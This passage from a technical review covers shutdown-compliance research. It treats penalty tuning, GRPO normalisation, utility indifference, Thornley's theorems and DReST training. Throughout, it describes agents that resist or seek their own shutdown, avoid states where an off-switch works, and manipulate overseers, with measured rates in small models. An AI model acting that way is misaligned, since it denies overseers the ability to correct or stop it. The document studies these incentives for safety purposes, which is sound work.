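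Pandit and colleagues' other main change is to the cost model. They argue that ranking responses by harmfulness can push a harmless response's score into the unsafe range just because raters preferred an even safer one. They calculate that this happens once such comparisons outnumber safety labels by about two to one. They therefore train a classifier on safety labels alone. On 1,000 examples from the Safe RLHF test data, the original cost model caught all 534 unsafe responses but also flagged 422 of the 466 safe ones. A version of the new classifier trained on the same data wrongly flagged 22 safe responses and missed 8 unsafe ones.

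To separate the two changes, they trained a model with each combination of cost model and objective, and human evaluators judged the responses.

| Cost model | Objective | Safe | Safe and helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Adjustable multiplier | 64.0% | 59.2% |
| Safe RLHF | Fixed rectified penalty | 70.3% | 63.0% |
| New classifier | Adjustable multiplier | 75.3% | 65.6% |
| New classifier | Fixed rectified penalty | 93.6% | 90.3% |

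The new penalty alone adds about 6 percentage points to the share of safe responses and the new cost model alone adds about 11, but together they add almost 30. The prompts came from the developers' own dataset, so the gains may be smaller on other prompts.

Many responses to adversarial prompts remained unsafe with $\lambda$ between 3 and 10. At $\lambda = 30$, the cost model rated every response safe, but helpfulness fell substantially. In theory, a larger rectified penalty shouldn't make a compliant policy less helpful, so the drop probably reflects imperfect training.

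Pandit and colleagues also apply the penalty to individual responses after training. The model generates several candidates, and the system picks the one with the highest reward after subtracting a penalty for any cost above the limit. In a test with 80 prompts and ten candidates for each, a human expert judged 76 of the chosen responses safe, compared with 49 for Safe RLHF.

If the checker is perfect, the system has to choose a violation only when all ten candidates are violations. When each candidate has an independent 5% chance of being a violation, this happens about once in ten trillion attempts. But on a prompt where the chance is 76%, it happens about 6% of the time. An agent that shut down whenever no candidate passed would commit only the violations that its checker missed.

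## How penalty tuning fails during training

The size of the penalty coefficient affects how well an agent learns, because training algorithms take finite steps based on noisy samples. In theory, a designer who tolerates no violations can use any coefficient above the threshold, but during training a coefficient can be too large as well as too small. Some algorithms also rescale rewards in a way that cancels out the coefficient.

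### When the penalty is only a price

If the penalty is below the threshold, the agent gains more from ignoring a stop request than it loses to the penalty. Its total score rises as it learns to ignore these requests, so developers who watch only the total will think that training is going well. They need to track violations separately to see the problem.

A fixed penalty can also become too small partway through training. An agent that ignores a stop request gains the reward it can get by continuing, and that reward grows as the agent gets better at its task. If the remaining work is worth 10, an agent that can finish only a fifth of it early in training gains 2 by continuing, and a penalty of 5 deters it. Once the agent can finish all of the work, it gains 10, and the same penalty no longer deters it.

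Nangue Tasse and colleagues tested penalties from 0 to 5 in a small gridworld with a lava square. The agent earned 1 for reaching the goal and lost 0.1 per step, and a random move replaced its chosen one a quarter of the time. With small penalties, it learned unsafe policies that ended runs early, probably because falling into the lava let it avoid losing 0.1 for each further step. With large penalties, it learned to avoid the lava but took longer to settle on a policy.

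### Why large penalties slow learning

Penalty tuning can fail because large penalties make scores noisy. Suppose the agent violates the rule in 1% of runs. A penalty of 20 gives each run's score a standard deviation of about 2, while a penalty of 1,000 gives it one of about 100. With the larger penalty, the average over 100 runs is uncertain by about 10, so the algorithm can't reliably detect a task improvement worth 1. Belouadah and colleagues similarly warn that the large coefficients an exact penalty requires can amplify errors in estimated gradients.

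Large penalties also make training overshoot. In the example where the overrun $x$ earns $10x$, with a tolerance of 0.1 and a rectified penalty, each update might change $x$ by 0.001 times the slope of the penalised score. Below the limit the slope is 10, so $x$ rises by 0.01 per update. Above the limit, a coefficient of 20 makes the slope $-10$, and $x$ then stays within about 0.01 of the limit. A coefficient of 1,000 makes the slope $-990$, so the first update past the limit sends $x$ back to zero, and $x$ takes about ten more updates to return. Updates a hundredth of the size would prevent the jump, but $x$ would then take 1,000 updates to climb from zero to the limit. Both coefficients have the same exact optimum, but the larger one makes the problem badly conditioned, meaning that no single step size suits both sides of the limit.

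A large penalty can also teach the agent to do nothing. Early in training, agents break rules by accident. Suppose each attempt at a task worth 10 has a 5% chance of causing a violation. Any penalty above 200 then makes it better not to try, and an agent that never tries doesn't get the practice it needs to become safe. But deterring the earlier shortcut, which only occasionally disables the off-switch, requires a penalty above 1,000. If the environment contains both the task and the shortcut, no constant penalty works throughout training.

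The designer could start with a small penalty and raise it as the agent improves. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016) found in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* that phasing in large penalties over many episodes made training more stable. But the agent may learn to commit violations while the penalty is small and have to unlearn this later.

### How reward scaling can erase the coefficient

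Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm for training language models, comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each prompt, the model generates a group of responses, 64 in that paper's experiments. The algorithm then converts each response's reward $r_i$ into an advantage,

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)},$$

which sets how strongly training raises or lowers the probability of that response.

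Suppose a group contains eight responses with equal task reward, and one of them is a violation with penalty $p$. The penalty lowers the group's mean by $p/8$, so the violation is $7p/8$ below the mean and the other responses are $p/8$ above it. The standard deviation is $\sqrt7\,p/8$. Dividing by it cancels $p$:

$$A_{\text{violation}} = -\sqrt7 \approx -2.65, \qquad A_{\text{other}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt7} \approx 0.38.$$

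A penalty of 0.01 therefore has the same effect as a penalty of one million. (These figures use a standard deviation that divides by the group size, as *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) defines it. Dividing by the size minus one gives $-2.47$.)

If the violation also gains 10 in task reward, its total reward differs from the others by $10 - p$, where $p$ is the penalty, and only the sign of that difference matters. The penalty must still exceed 10 to deter violations, but a penalty of 11 now deters them as strongly as a penalty of 1,000.

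This matters when training keeps a model close to a reference policy. Without normalisation, raising the penalty always makes violations rarer, despite the KL term. GRPO adds the KL term after normalising the rewards, so the designer can't outweigh it by raising the penalty. Take the earlier example with two possible responses, a KL weight $\beta$ of 1 and a reference policy that ignores 5% of stop requests. With groups of eight, the average update stops lowering the violation rate once the log-odds of a violation are about $\sqrt7/\beta$ below the reference policy's. That leaves a rate of about 0.4% for every penalty above 10, whereas a penalty of 20.9 without normalisation gives a rate of one in a million. Groups of 64 would lower the rate to about two in 100,000. A smaller $\beta$ also helps, and at the value of 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath* the lowest reachable rate is negligible.

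The size of the penalty does matter when the other responses differ in quality. With one violation in a group of eight and a penalty of 1,000, the standard deviation of the rewards is about 331, so a difference of 1 in task reward between two compliant responses shrinks to about 0.003 after normalization. With a penalty of 20, it would be about 0.15. The model can still learn the task from groups that contain no violations. About two thirds of groups of eight contain none when 5% of responses are violations, but only 6% do when 30% are.

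Normalisation does have one benefit, which is that it penalises violations more strongly when they are rare. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that dividing by the standard deviation gives larger advantages on prompts where nearly all responses are correct or nearly all are incorrect. By the same arithmetic, a violation gets an advantage of $-1$ when half the responses in the group are violations and $-2.65$ when only one in eight is.

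### Normalising rewards and violations separately

Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, combined GRPO with adjustable Lagrange multipliers and ran into the same problem. If the algorithm adds up reward and penalties before normalising, each multiplier $\lambda_k$ acts as if it were

$$\tilde\lambda_k = \lambda_k\,\frac{\sigma_{C_k}}{\sigma_S},$$

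where $\sigma_{C_k}$ is the standard deviation of that constraint's cost within the group and $\sigma_S$ is that of the combined score. The combined score depends on all the multipliers, so raising one of them also changes the effective weights of the reward and the other constraints.

Their remedy is to normalise the reward and each cost separately, then combine them with weights that add up to 1. In the group of eight with equal task rewards, the violation's advantage becomes $-2.65\lambda$, so it again depends on the multiplier.

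Separate normalisation also changes what the multiplier has to outweigh. If rewards differ only by a fixed bonus for violations, reward and cost have the same size after normalisation. Training then discourages violations whenever the constraint's weight exceeds the reward's, whether the bonus is 10 or 10,000. This may be convenient for a designer, but penalty thresholds derived for unscaled rewards no longer apply. Girgis and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't exactly preserve the original Lagrangian objective.

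Both versions started from a small vision-language model and were tested on a driving benchmark. The table shows results for real scenes. The constrained versions had a target of 99% compliance with each rule, and the fixed-weight versions put 80% of the total weight on staying within the drivable area.

| Training method | Stayed in drivable area | No at-fault collision | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
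| Before reinforcement learning | 78.9% | 95.3% | 0.651 |
| Reward of zero after any violation | 80.0% | 89.7% | 0.612 |
| Fixed weights, combined first | 64.3% | 88.7% | 0.463 |
| Fixed weights, normalised separately | 76.5% | 93.2% | 0.623 |
| Multipliers, combined first | 88.7% | 95.5% | 0.743 |
| Multipliers, normalised separately | 92.8% | 95.7% | 0.774 |

When the reward terms were combined using fixed weights before normalising, the model left the drivable area more often than it had before training, even though the rule against leaving it had most of the weight. Setting the reward to zero after any violation also lowered the overall score. Girgis and colleagues suggest that zeroing the reward removes too much of the learning signal. For example, if every response in a group breaks some rule, they all get zero and the model can't learn which was closest to compliance. The multipliers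 did much better, but even the best version missed the 99% target on both rules in the table.

In their gridworld test, by contrast, the version that combined the terms before normalising kept violations near zero, while separate normalisation let violations rise towards the permitted 1%. Girgis and colleagues count the near-zero rate against the first version because it left the permitted risk unused. For a strict shutdown rule, near-zero violations would be better, but the driving results show that a designer can't rely on the distortion to favour safety.

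### Violations that are too rare to sample

Most algorithms for training language models learn from the model's own responses. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* that such training directly lowers the probability of a bad response only when the model produces it. Otherwise, the probability can fall only indirectly, when training makes other responses more likely or suppresses similar ones. As training makes bad responses rarer, it has fewer chances to suppress them further.

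The stop-request example shows how much this slows learning. Let $q$ be the probability of ignoring a request, with a gain of 10 and a penalty $p$ above 10. Without normalisation or a KL term, and with a step size of $\eta$, the average update lowers the log-odds of a violation by about $\eta(p-10)q$ when $q$ is small. The updates shrink in proportion to $q$ itself, so after many updates $t$,

$$q \approx \frac{1}{\eta(p-10)\,t}.$$

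Each tenfold reduction in the violation rate therefore takes ten times as many updates. If the model needs 1,000 updates to reach a rate of one in 1,000, it needs about a million to reach one in a million. At a rate of one in a million, with 1,000 samples per update, a violation appears only about once in 1,000 updates. Training can stop long before the model reaches the exact optimum, even though the optimum may have an acceptably low violation rate.

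Zhao and colleagues demonstrated the slowdown with a small language model that completed the prompt "This man is a" with at most two tokens. This limit let them calculate the total probability of offensive completions exactly. Two standard algorithms lowered it quickly at first but made little further progress. Their method trains a second model to produce low-reward responses that the main model might still give, and then lowers the main model's probability of producing them. This method reached a much lower final probability with almost the same average reward. Each method drew the same number of samples, so their method made only half as many updates.

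More simply, developers can include many stop requests in training. This helps the agent learn to obey them, but does less to prevent it from disabling a switch in unusual ways, which developers may not think to include in training.

### Forgetting what training has penalised

A network can also forget what it has learned. Lipton and colleagues studied this in deep Q-networks, which estimate the return from each action and usually train on a buffer of recent experience. Once the agent avoids a catastrophe, new experience gradually pushes the old examples out of the buffer. The network keeps changing, but its training data no longer shows that the catastrophe is bad. A larger penalty doesn't solve this, because it disappears from the buffer along with the examples.

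Adventure Seeker is a game designed to show the effect. The player stands on a hill and moves left or right. It earns more reward the higher it stands, but if it goes too far right, it falls off and the run ends. The network soon learned to avoid the edge. With further training, it began moving right from every position and fell off again. In Cart-Pole, a standard balancing task, the network settled into a constant rate of failures.

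Their remedy was a separate "fear model" that predicts whether a catastrophe is likely within a set number of steps. It trains on equal numbers of safe and dangerous states and never discards the dangerous ones. The agent receives a penalty proportional to the predicted danger. In Adventure Seeker, agents with a fear model stopped falling within 14 runs.

The warning has to come early enough for the agent to avoid a catastrophe. In Cart-Pole, some runs failed when the fear model looked only five steps ahead, because by then the agent could no longer recover. Lipton and colleagues used 20 steps instead. In the Atari game Seaquest, the fear model raised the score but left the rate of catastrophes about the same. Lipton and colleagues suggest that the agent may have been trading lives for points. If so, it was still weighing the penalty against the reward rather than treating it as a hard limit.

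These were small networks, so the results don't show how quickly a modern language model would forget. But GRPO and similar algorithms generate new responses at each stage and don't normally keep old violations for later training. Stop requests therefore stay in the training data only if developers keep adding them.

### Searching for a coefficient

The usual way to choose a coefficient is to train the model, check the result and try again. In one example from Ramirez and colleagues, the goal was a network with at least half its parameters set to zero. Finding a suitable coefficient took seven complete training runs: two to bracket the target and five to get within one percentage point of it.

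In a second test, Ramirez and colleagues required a classifier to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. They tried 20 penalty coefficients spread over six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest gave at most 54%, and the six largest overshot to 75% or more. They then used the same 20 values as step sizes for a Lagrange multiplier that adjusted during training. Fifteen reached the target, and the five smallest failed because the multiplier grew too slowly. With the multiplier, the classifier was 84% accurate at the target, compared with 74% for the penalty coefficient that met the requirement most narrowly. Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that a finer search between 1 and 2.15 might well find a coefficient that works.

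Both tests used weighted-sum penalties and required an intermediate level. For a strict shutdown rule, the coefficient only has to be above the threshold and small enough for training to work. But the designer may not know either limit, and, as in the shortcut example, there may be no coefficient that satisfies both.

### What adaptive multipliers solve

Instead of relying on a hand-tuned coefficient, the algorithm can adjust the coefficient itself during training, as a multiplier. This can replace several training runs with one, and in tests by Ramirez and colleagues it made each run at most about 5% slower. The multiplier can also rise as the agent gets better at its task and has more to gain from a violation.

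A penalty multiplier rises only after violations, and it can oscillate when the limit on the violation rate is above zero. Sampling noise makes this worse. Suppose the true violation rate is one in 10,000, exactly at the limit, and each update uses 1,000 runs. In about nine updates in ten, the runs will contain no violations and the multiplier will fall. Each of the other updates will raise it by at least nine times as much as one of those updates lowers it.

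Some algorithms reduce the oscillation by treating the multiplier as a controller. The ordinary update adds up past violations. A PI (proportional-integral) controller also reacts to the current violation, so the penalty strengthens immediately and eases off as the agent returns to compliance. A PID controller also responds to how fast the violation is changing. Ramirez and colleagues tested PI control on their cosine example, where ordinary multiplier updates fail to converge. With enough damping, it found the correct solution at every limit they tried, but the designer also has to choose the amount of damping.

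The method that Belouadah and colleagues propose, CSPO, adds a temporary correction to the multiplier whenever the cost exceeds its limit by some amount $g$:

$$\lambda_{\text{effective}} = \lambda + \frac{\alpha\,\max(0, g)}{\lVert\nabla g\rVert^2 + \epsilon}.$$

Here $\nabla g$ is the gradient of the cost with respect to the network's parameters, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The correction is stronger where the cost changes slowly and weaker where it changes quickly, which reduces overshooting. The table compares CSPO with three other methods on the nine simulated tasks with a cost limit of 25.

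| Method | Tasks over the limit | Highest final cost | Reward on PointGoal task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary multiplier (PPO-Lag) | 4 | 30.5 | 21.8 |
| PID-controlled multiplier (CPPO-PID) | 4 | 32.7 | 6.4 |
| Adaptive penalty (EPO) | 1 | 25.2 | 20.2 |
| Multiplier with correction (CSPO) | 0 | 24.5 | 23.8 |

The PID controller did no better than the ordinary multiplier at meeting the limit, and it earned far less reward on PointGoal, a navigation task. Its settings may partly explain these results, but a method that needs careful settings still has the tuning problem. The adaptive penalty exceeded the limit only once, by 0.2, though it often earned less reward than CSPO.

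CSPO has limitations too. Belouadah and colleagues used $\alpha = 0.85$ for locomotion tasks and 0.3 for navigation, although they propose a rule that sets it automatically. Violations still occurred during training. On the three locomotion tasks with reported recovery times, the policy took an average of two to seven training rounds to get back under the limit, depending on the task and how steeply the cost changed. They also warn that the correction may work less well when cost signals are sparse or change abruptly, as they would for a rule about disabling a switch. Their analysis also assumes a strictly feasible policy, which cannot exist when the limit is zero.

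Nangue Tasse and colleagues tested a limit of zero collisions in a navigation task where any collision ended the run. Agents trained with two constrained algorithms, one of which has an adjustable multiplier, earned high rewards but still collided often. The researchers' own method bases the penalty on the range of returns the agent expects and raises it as that range widens. Agents trained this way collided much less often but earned less reward. The penalty estimate leaves out controllability, which measures how much the agent's choices affect safety. In an unpredictable environment, the penalty can therefore start too low and rise only as the agent has accidents.

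## Neither preventing nor causing shutdown

The stop-request example assumed that the agent cannot affect whether a request arrives. If it can, a penalty for ignoring requests is not enough. Suppose the agent expects 10 more units of reward if it keeps running, and the penalty for ignoring a request is 20. It complies with every request, losing those 10 units each time. Lowering the probability of a request from 50% to 10% therefore raises its expected reward by 4, and the penalty never applies because the agent never ignores a request.

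A system with a hard constraint to obey shutdown requests can also still avoid states where the shutdown button works. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) analysed a small game in which a system has a faulty reward function 10% of the time. With the system hard-coded to shut down on request, the human could earn 0.9 on average. But when the system could take a route that avoided those states, the faulty version took it, and the human's expected result was negative whatever orders they gave.

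### Paying the agent to accept shutdown

A designer could pay the agent for being shut down. Let $V$ be the value of continuing, $c$ the payment and $x$ the probability that someone presses the button. The agent then expects

$$(1-x)V + xc = V - x(V-c).$$

If $c$ is below $V$, this total falls as $x$ rises, so the agent gains by preventing the press. If $c$ is above $V$, the agent gains by causing the press. Only $c = V$ removes both incentives, whereas an exact penalty works at every coefficient above its threshold.

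If interference lowers the value of continuing, the agent will leave the shutdown button alone for a range of shutdown rewards. Suppose the button has a 50% chance of being pressed, and the agent can raise or lower that chance by 40 percentage points. If the value of continuing, $V$, is 10 and interference lowers it by 1, the agent leaves the button alone for any reward between 7.75 and 10.25. If interference lowers it by only 0.1, the range shrinks to between 9.775 and 10.025. Soares and colleagues prove more generally that, for any given loss from interference, a low enough reward makes preventing shutdown worthwhile and a high enough one makes causing it worthwhile.

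A fixed shutdown reward also stops matching the reward the agent could still earn, because that amount changes as the agent works. When only 2 units remain to be earned, a shutdown reward of 10 gives the agent a reason to get itself shut down. If it then finds work worth another 20 units, the same shutdown reward gives it a reason to resist.

### Utility indifference

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, proposed a compensating utility term that adjusts itself. In the motivating scenario, a person will blow up an AI at the first sign of defection, so the AI has a reason to seize the detonator first. Armstrong wanted to make the AI indifferent to the explosion without having to understand its goals.

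The method ties the explosion to a random event, such as a quantum measurement. For each history up to that event, let $U_1$ be the AI's expected utility if the event happens and $U_0$ its expected utility if it doesn't. In every world where the event happens, the method changes the AI's utility from $u$ to

$$u - U_1 + U_0.$$

Both outcomes now have the same expected utility, and Armstrong proves that the AI's earlier decisions don't depend on the event's probability.

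Soares and colleagues applied a variation of this to the shutdown button. Their agent maximises a task utility $U_N$ if nobody presses the button, and $U_S + f(a)$ if someone does. Here $U_S$ rewards shutting down, $a$ is the agent's action before the press, and

$$f(a) = \mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{not pressed};\, a] - \mathbb{E}[U_S \mid \text{pressed};\, a].$$

The first term gives the agent the value it would have expected without the press, and the second subtracts the value it expects from shutdown. Because $f$ doesn't depend on what the agent does after the press, the agent still prefers to shut down then. It also won't accept any loss, however small, just to change the probability of a press.

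But the construction makes the agent act as if it were certain that nobody will press the button, so it has no reason to keep its successors stoppable. If it writes software for construction machinery, it won't accept even a slight inconvenience to make the machinery halt when someone presses the button.

The agent may also arrange for the button to be pressed when an outcome is bad. Suppose a coin toss gives it 10 for heads and 0 for tails. If it only watches, it expects 5. If it builds an arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads, so the expected task utility given no press is 10. The correction then gives the agent 10 on tails as well, so it expects 10 instead of 5 and builds the arm. Soares and colleagues suggest that counterfactual reasoning might fix this problem, but they consider the problem with successors harder.

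Carey found that the point at which the designer calculates the compensating reward also matters. If the compensating reward equals what the agent expects to receive once it has reached a state with a working button, even a trivial incentive to avoid that state will make the agent do so. Keeping the agent exactly indifferent at every stage prevents this, but often leaves its preferred action undefined. If the agent breaks ties by deferring to the human, it will defer whenever it could affect shutdown, which defeats the purpose of giving it autonomy.

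### Why the sign of the reward matters

If an agent gets no explicit reward for being shut down, shutdown is still equivalent to a reward of zero, because it ends all later reward. An agent that expects positive total reward from continuing therefore has a reason to prevent shutdown, and one that expects negative total reward has a reason to cause it.

*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) studies idealised agents related to AIXI, a theoretical agent that can learn any computable environment. It defines death as the point after which the agent receives no more observations or rewards, and shows that this is equivalent to entering a permanent state with zero reward. It also proves that if rewards are never negative and some alternative has positive value, an agent that knows its environment avoids any action certain to kill it. If rewards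 are always negative, the agent takes such an action whenever one is available.

Adding a constant to every reward usually leaves the best policy unchanged, but not when the agent can end the run. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that earns 0.5 per step values continuing at 5. If the designer subtracts 1 from every reward, the value of continuing becomes $-5$, so the agent seeks shutdown instead of resisting it.

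Penalties for violations can have the same effect. Suppose an agent earns 1 per step but has a 1% chance per step of an accidental violation. With a penalty of 200, it loses an average of 1 per step, so it would do better if it were shut down. Raising the penalty to prevent one kind of violation may therefore encourage another, in which the agent causes its own shutdown, unless it can learn to avoid the accidents.

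*Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) notes that an agent of the second kind does not resist shutdown but will shut down immediately if it can. Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, argue that this can be a safety feature because such an agent would shut itself down instead of harming people if it escaped human control. They acknowledge the objection that it might manipulate people into shutting it down, but think this problem is not so serious. Their proposal gives up the ban on causing shutdown, so it offers no way to satisfy the full rule.

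### Penalising a change in the shutdown probability

A designer can instead leave the value of shutdown alone and penalise interference. Let $g$ be the probability of a press if the agent leaves the button alone, and let $\Delta = V - c$ be the difference in value between continuing and being shut down. With an absolute-value penalty, the agent's score is

$$V - x\Delta - p\,|x - g|.$$

Leaving the button alone scores $V - g\Delta$. Compared with that, changing the probability to $x$ gains

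$$(g-x)\Delta - p\,|x-g| \;\le\; (|\Delta| - p)\,|x-g|.$$

If $p$ exceeds $|\Delta|$, the right side is negative for every $x$ other than $g$. The penalty is therefore exact and deters both preventing and causing shutdown. The threshold doesn't depend on $g$ or on how easy interference is.

In the example, $V = 10$ and $c = 0$, so any coefficient above 10 is enough. The designer needs only an upper bound on $|\Delta|$, whereas a payment requires its exact value. If the designer combines the two methods, the payment can be approximate. With a coefficient of 12, any payment between $-2$ and 22 keeps $|\Delta|$ below 12.

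A squared penalty, $p(x-g)^2$, has no such threshold. If the agent can vary the probability continuously, its best choice is

$$x = g - \frac{\Delta}{2p},$$

or the nearest possible probability if this falls outside the range from 0 to 1. With $\Delta = 10$ and $p = 100$, the agent lowers the probability of a press by 5 percentage points. If that probability was 50%, it becomes 45%. But if it was only 1%, the agent prevents shutdown altogether. Even to leave half of that 1%, the designer would need a coefficient of 1,000. A squared penalty is therefore least suitable where operators rarely need the button.

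Nayebi's switch-access term is a related penalty, though it concerns the probability that the switch works.

The main difficulty is deciding which changes to penalise. Good work gives people less reason to press the button. If it lowers the probability of a press from 20% to 5%, a coefficient of 12 produces a penalty of 1.8. An honest report of a serious mistake might raise the probability from 5% to 50%, and the resulting penalty of 5.4 would discourage the agent from reporting it. Thornley (2025) draws a similar distinction in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, where avoiding early shutdown by manipulating the user counts as resistance but avoiding it by satisfying the user does not. The penalty has to exempt legitimate influence, and it is then exact only for what the designer has defined as interference.

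### Thornley's first theorem

Thornley proves that a broad class of agents will interfere with the button, and penalising interference works by breaking one of his assumptions. In his setting, choosing Prevent, Leave or Cause changes only the probability of a press, not what is likely to happen after a press or after no press. The agent compares lotteries, which are probability distributions over trajectories, the full sequences of states and actions in a run. The theorem has six assumptions:

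1. *Option Set Independence.* The agent's preference between two lotteries doesn't depend on which other lotteries are available.
2. *Backward Induction.* The agent predicts what it would choose at the next step and uses these predictions to evaluate its present actions.
3. *Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation.* The agent is indifferent between trajectories that differ only in whether it chose Prevent, Leave or Cause.
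4. *Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries.* Moving probability between two equally good parts of a lottery makes no difference to the agent.
5. *Transitivity.* This is the same axiom as in expected utility theory.
6. *Better Chances.* The agent prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher chance of X, with Y as the alternative.

**Theorem.** If such an agent prefers what it expects with the button unpressed to what it expects with the button pressed, it reliably chooses Prevent. If it has the opposite preference, it reliably chooses Cause.

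In outline, the proof uses Backward Induction to treat each action as a lottery between the pressed and unpressed outcomes. By the third assumption, interfering doesn't itself make either outcome worse. By Better Chances, the agent then prefers whichever action makes its preferred outcome most likely.

A penalty on interference violates the third assumption, because choosing Prevent lowers the agent's score by $p(g-f)$ even if the rest of the run is identical. Here $f$ is the probability of a press under Prevent. Thornley points out that utility indifference violates the first assumption instead.

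His second theorem explains why agents will often have a preference about the button. It assumes Option Set Independence, Transitivity and Completeness (the agent can compare any two lotteries). If such an agent has no preference between two lotteries, improving either one makes the agent prefer it to the other. Thornley illustrates this with an agent that discovers between 0 and 5 facts in a short run or a long one, and always prefers more facts in runs of the same length. The agent can lack a preference in at most six of the 36 pairs of a short run and a long run. The theorem extends the balancing problem beyond agents that maximise expected utility.

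The third theorem shows that patient agents will make sacrifices to act on these preferences. Suppose an agent would rather discover 101 facts at the second step than 50 at the first, and that doing nothing for a step before shutdown has no value. The agent will then give up the 50 facts to prevent shutdown at the second step. More patient agents will give up more.

An agent that maximises discounted reward will accept only a limited penalty for interfering. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and shutdown is worth 0, $\Delta$ cannot exceed $1/(1-\gamma)$. A larger penalty, applied when the agent interferes, is enough even if the button would have been pressed much later, because discounting only reduces the agent's gain.

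Thornley thinks the natural way to escape the first theorem is to train agents to be averse to manipulating the shutdown button. He keeps the theorem's assumption that agents lack this aversion because he doubts that training can make it general and strong enough. He concludes that such training can be at most part of a solution.

### Thorstad's reply

Thorstad argues that the first theorem overlooks conditional preferences. A dog may prefer eating something disgusting to leaving it alone, but still prefer to drop it when its owner tells it to. Thornley's agent acts on its unconditional preference about shutdown, since nobody in the model has asked it to stop.

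Thorstad therefore adds an earlier step in which a human may request shutdown. The request is evidence that continuing could be disastrous, so even an agent that satisfies all six assumptions may come to prefer shutdown. The request also becomes part of the trajectory, so an agent that cares about human preferences might be indifferent to interference when nobody has asked it to stop, but not after a request.

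On this view, the theorem supports pessimism only if we also assume that the agent will be badly confused about human preferences or largely unconcerned with them. Thorstad accepts that agents may not always do what people want, but he thinks it is a large step from there to an agent that causes a catastrophe after an emphatic warning.

This is a strong reply about obedience but a weaker one about non-interference, because the agent may still gain by making requests less likely before there is any request to obey. The appeal to evidence also depends on the agent interpreting requests correctly. In Carey's game, the faulty reward function has a sign error, so the system ranks the most harmful action as the best one whatever the human says. This happens in only 5% of games, but the human loses 50 in each, which outweighs everything the human can gain in the others.

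### Training agents to be neutral about run length

Thornley's own proposal drops Completeness. He wants agents to have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). Such an agent prefers some trajectories to others of the same length but has no preference between trajectories of different lengths. Thornley defines preference by behaviour, so an agent lacks a preference between two options if it chooses between them at random.

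In an uncertain environment, POST and some further conditions imply a rule he calls Neutrality+. The agent chooses lottery $X$ over $Y$ whenever

$$\sum_{l} u(X \mid l) > \sum_{l} u(Y \mid l),$$

where $u(X \mid l)$ is the expected utility of $X$ if the run has length $l$, and both lotteries allow the same lengths. The probabilities of the lengths don't appear. Suppose a short run is worth 2, a long run is worth 10, and each is equally likely. Interference would lower both values by 0.1 but make the long run 90% likely. Expected utility rises from 6 to 9.1, so an ordinary agent interferes. The neutral agent compares 12 with 11.8 and leaves the button alone.

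Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, introduced a reward function for training such agents, called Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories, or DReST. The agent plays a series of short games that look identical to it, and it can't remember its earlier choices. In game $i$, collecting a coin of value $c$ earns

$$\lambda^{\,a-\frac{i-1}{k}}\;\frac{c}{m}.$$

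Here $\lambda$ is a constant between 0 and 1, $a$ is the number of earlier games in which the agent chose the same run length, $k$ is the number of available lengths, and $m$ is the most the agent could collect in a run of that length. With $\lambda = 0.9$ and two lengths, if the agent has chosen the long run twice, choosing it again multiplies its reward by 0.9 and switching multiplies it by 1.11. The agent can't remember its earlier choices, so it can't alternate deliberately. Thornley and colleagues prove that every optimal policy chooses all lengths with equal probability and collects as much as possible in each.

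Dividing by $m$ makes all run lengths equally valuable, much as utility indifference balances the two outcomes. With a simple compensating reward, any error in that balance makes the agent prefer one outcome every time, but DReST is less sensitive to errors. Over a series of 32 games with $\lambda = 0.9$, if an error in $m$ overvalues long runs by 10%, the best policy chooses them about 50.5% of the time. A twofold error raises this only to about 54%.

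### Results with DReST

The first experiments used very simple agents in a single gridworld. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks with two standard algorithms, PPO and A2C, and tested them on 200 new gridworlds, each with coins and a button that delayed shutdown. Usefulness is the fraction of available coins the agent collected, given the run length it chose. Neutrality measures how random its choice of length was, and is 1 for an even split between two lengths.

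| Training | Usefulness | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary reward | 0.667 | 0.000 |
| PPO, DReST | 0.742 | 0.747 |
| A2C, ordinary reward | 0.635 | 0.000 |
| A2C, DReST | 0.742 | 0.769 |

For comparison, an agent that chose one of two lengths 79% of the time would have a neutrality of about 0.74. The ordinary agents did better than the DReST agents on the training gridworlds but worse on the new ones. Cullen and colleagues suspect that random choices helped prevent overfitting.

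They also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on written versions of the task. It then chose the best short run 564 times in 1,000 and the best long run 436 times. In a separate test, models could gain a higher expected reward by influencing a human overseer. Models trained with the ordinary reward did so 91% of the time, compared with 47% for DReST models.

A later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* reports a more demanding test on two larger models. In each of 500 prompts, the model could give up some value to make a longer run more likely, as in the example with values of 2 and 10. The models had trained only on choices whose outcomes were certain.

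| Model | Average probability of influencing shutdown | Prompts where this was the likeliest choice |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before DReST | 0.62 | 59% |
| Qwen3-8B after DReST | 0.30 | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B before DReST | 0.42 | 53% |
| Llama-3.1-8B after DReST | 0.23 | 0% |

Neutrality therefore carried over to a new kind of choice. Added randomness alone can't explain the change, because it would have moved the probabilities towards 0.5. But a fully neutral agent would never accept such a loss, and rates of 23% or 30% are still far from meeting a rule that allows no interference. In control tests, Qwen tended to influence shutdown when doing so improved its score at every run length, as the theory predicts. Llama still tended not to, so it may have learned a more general aversion.

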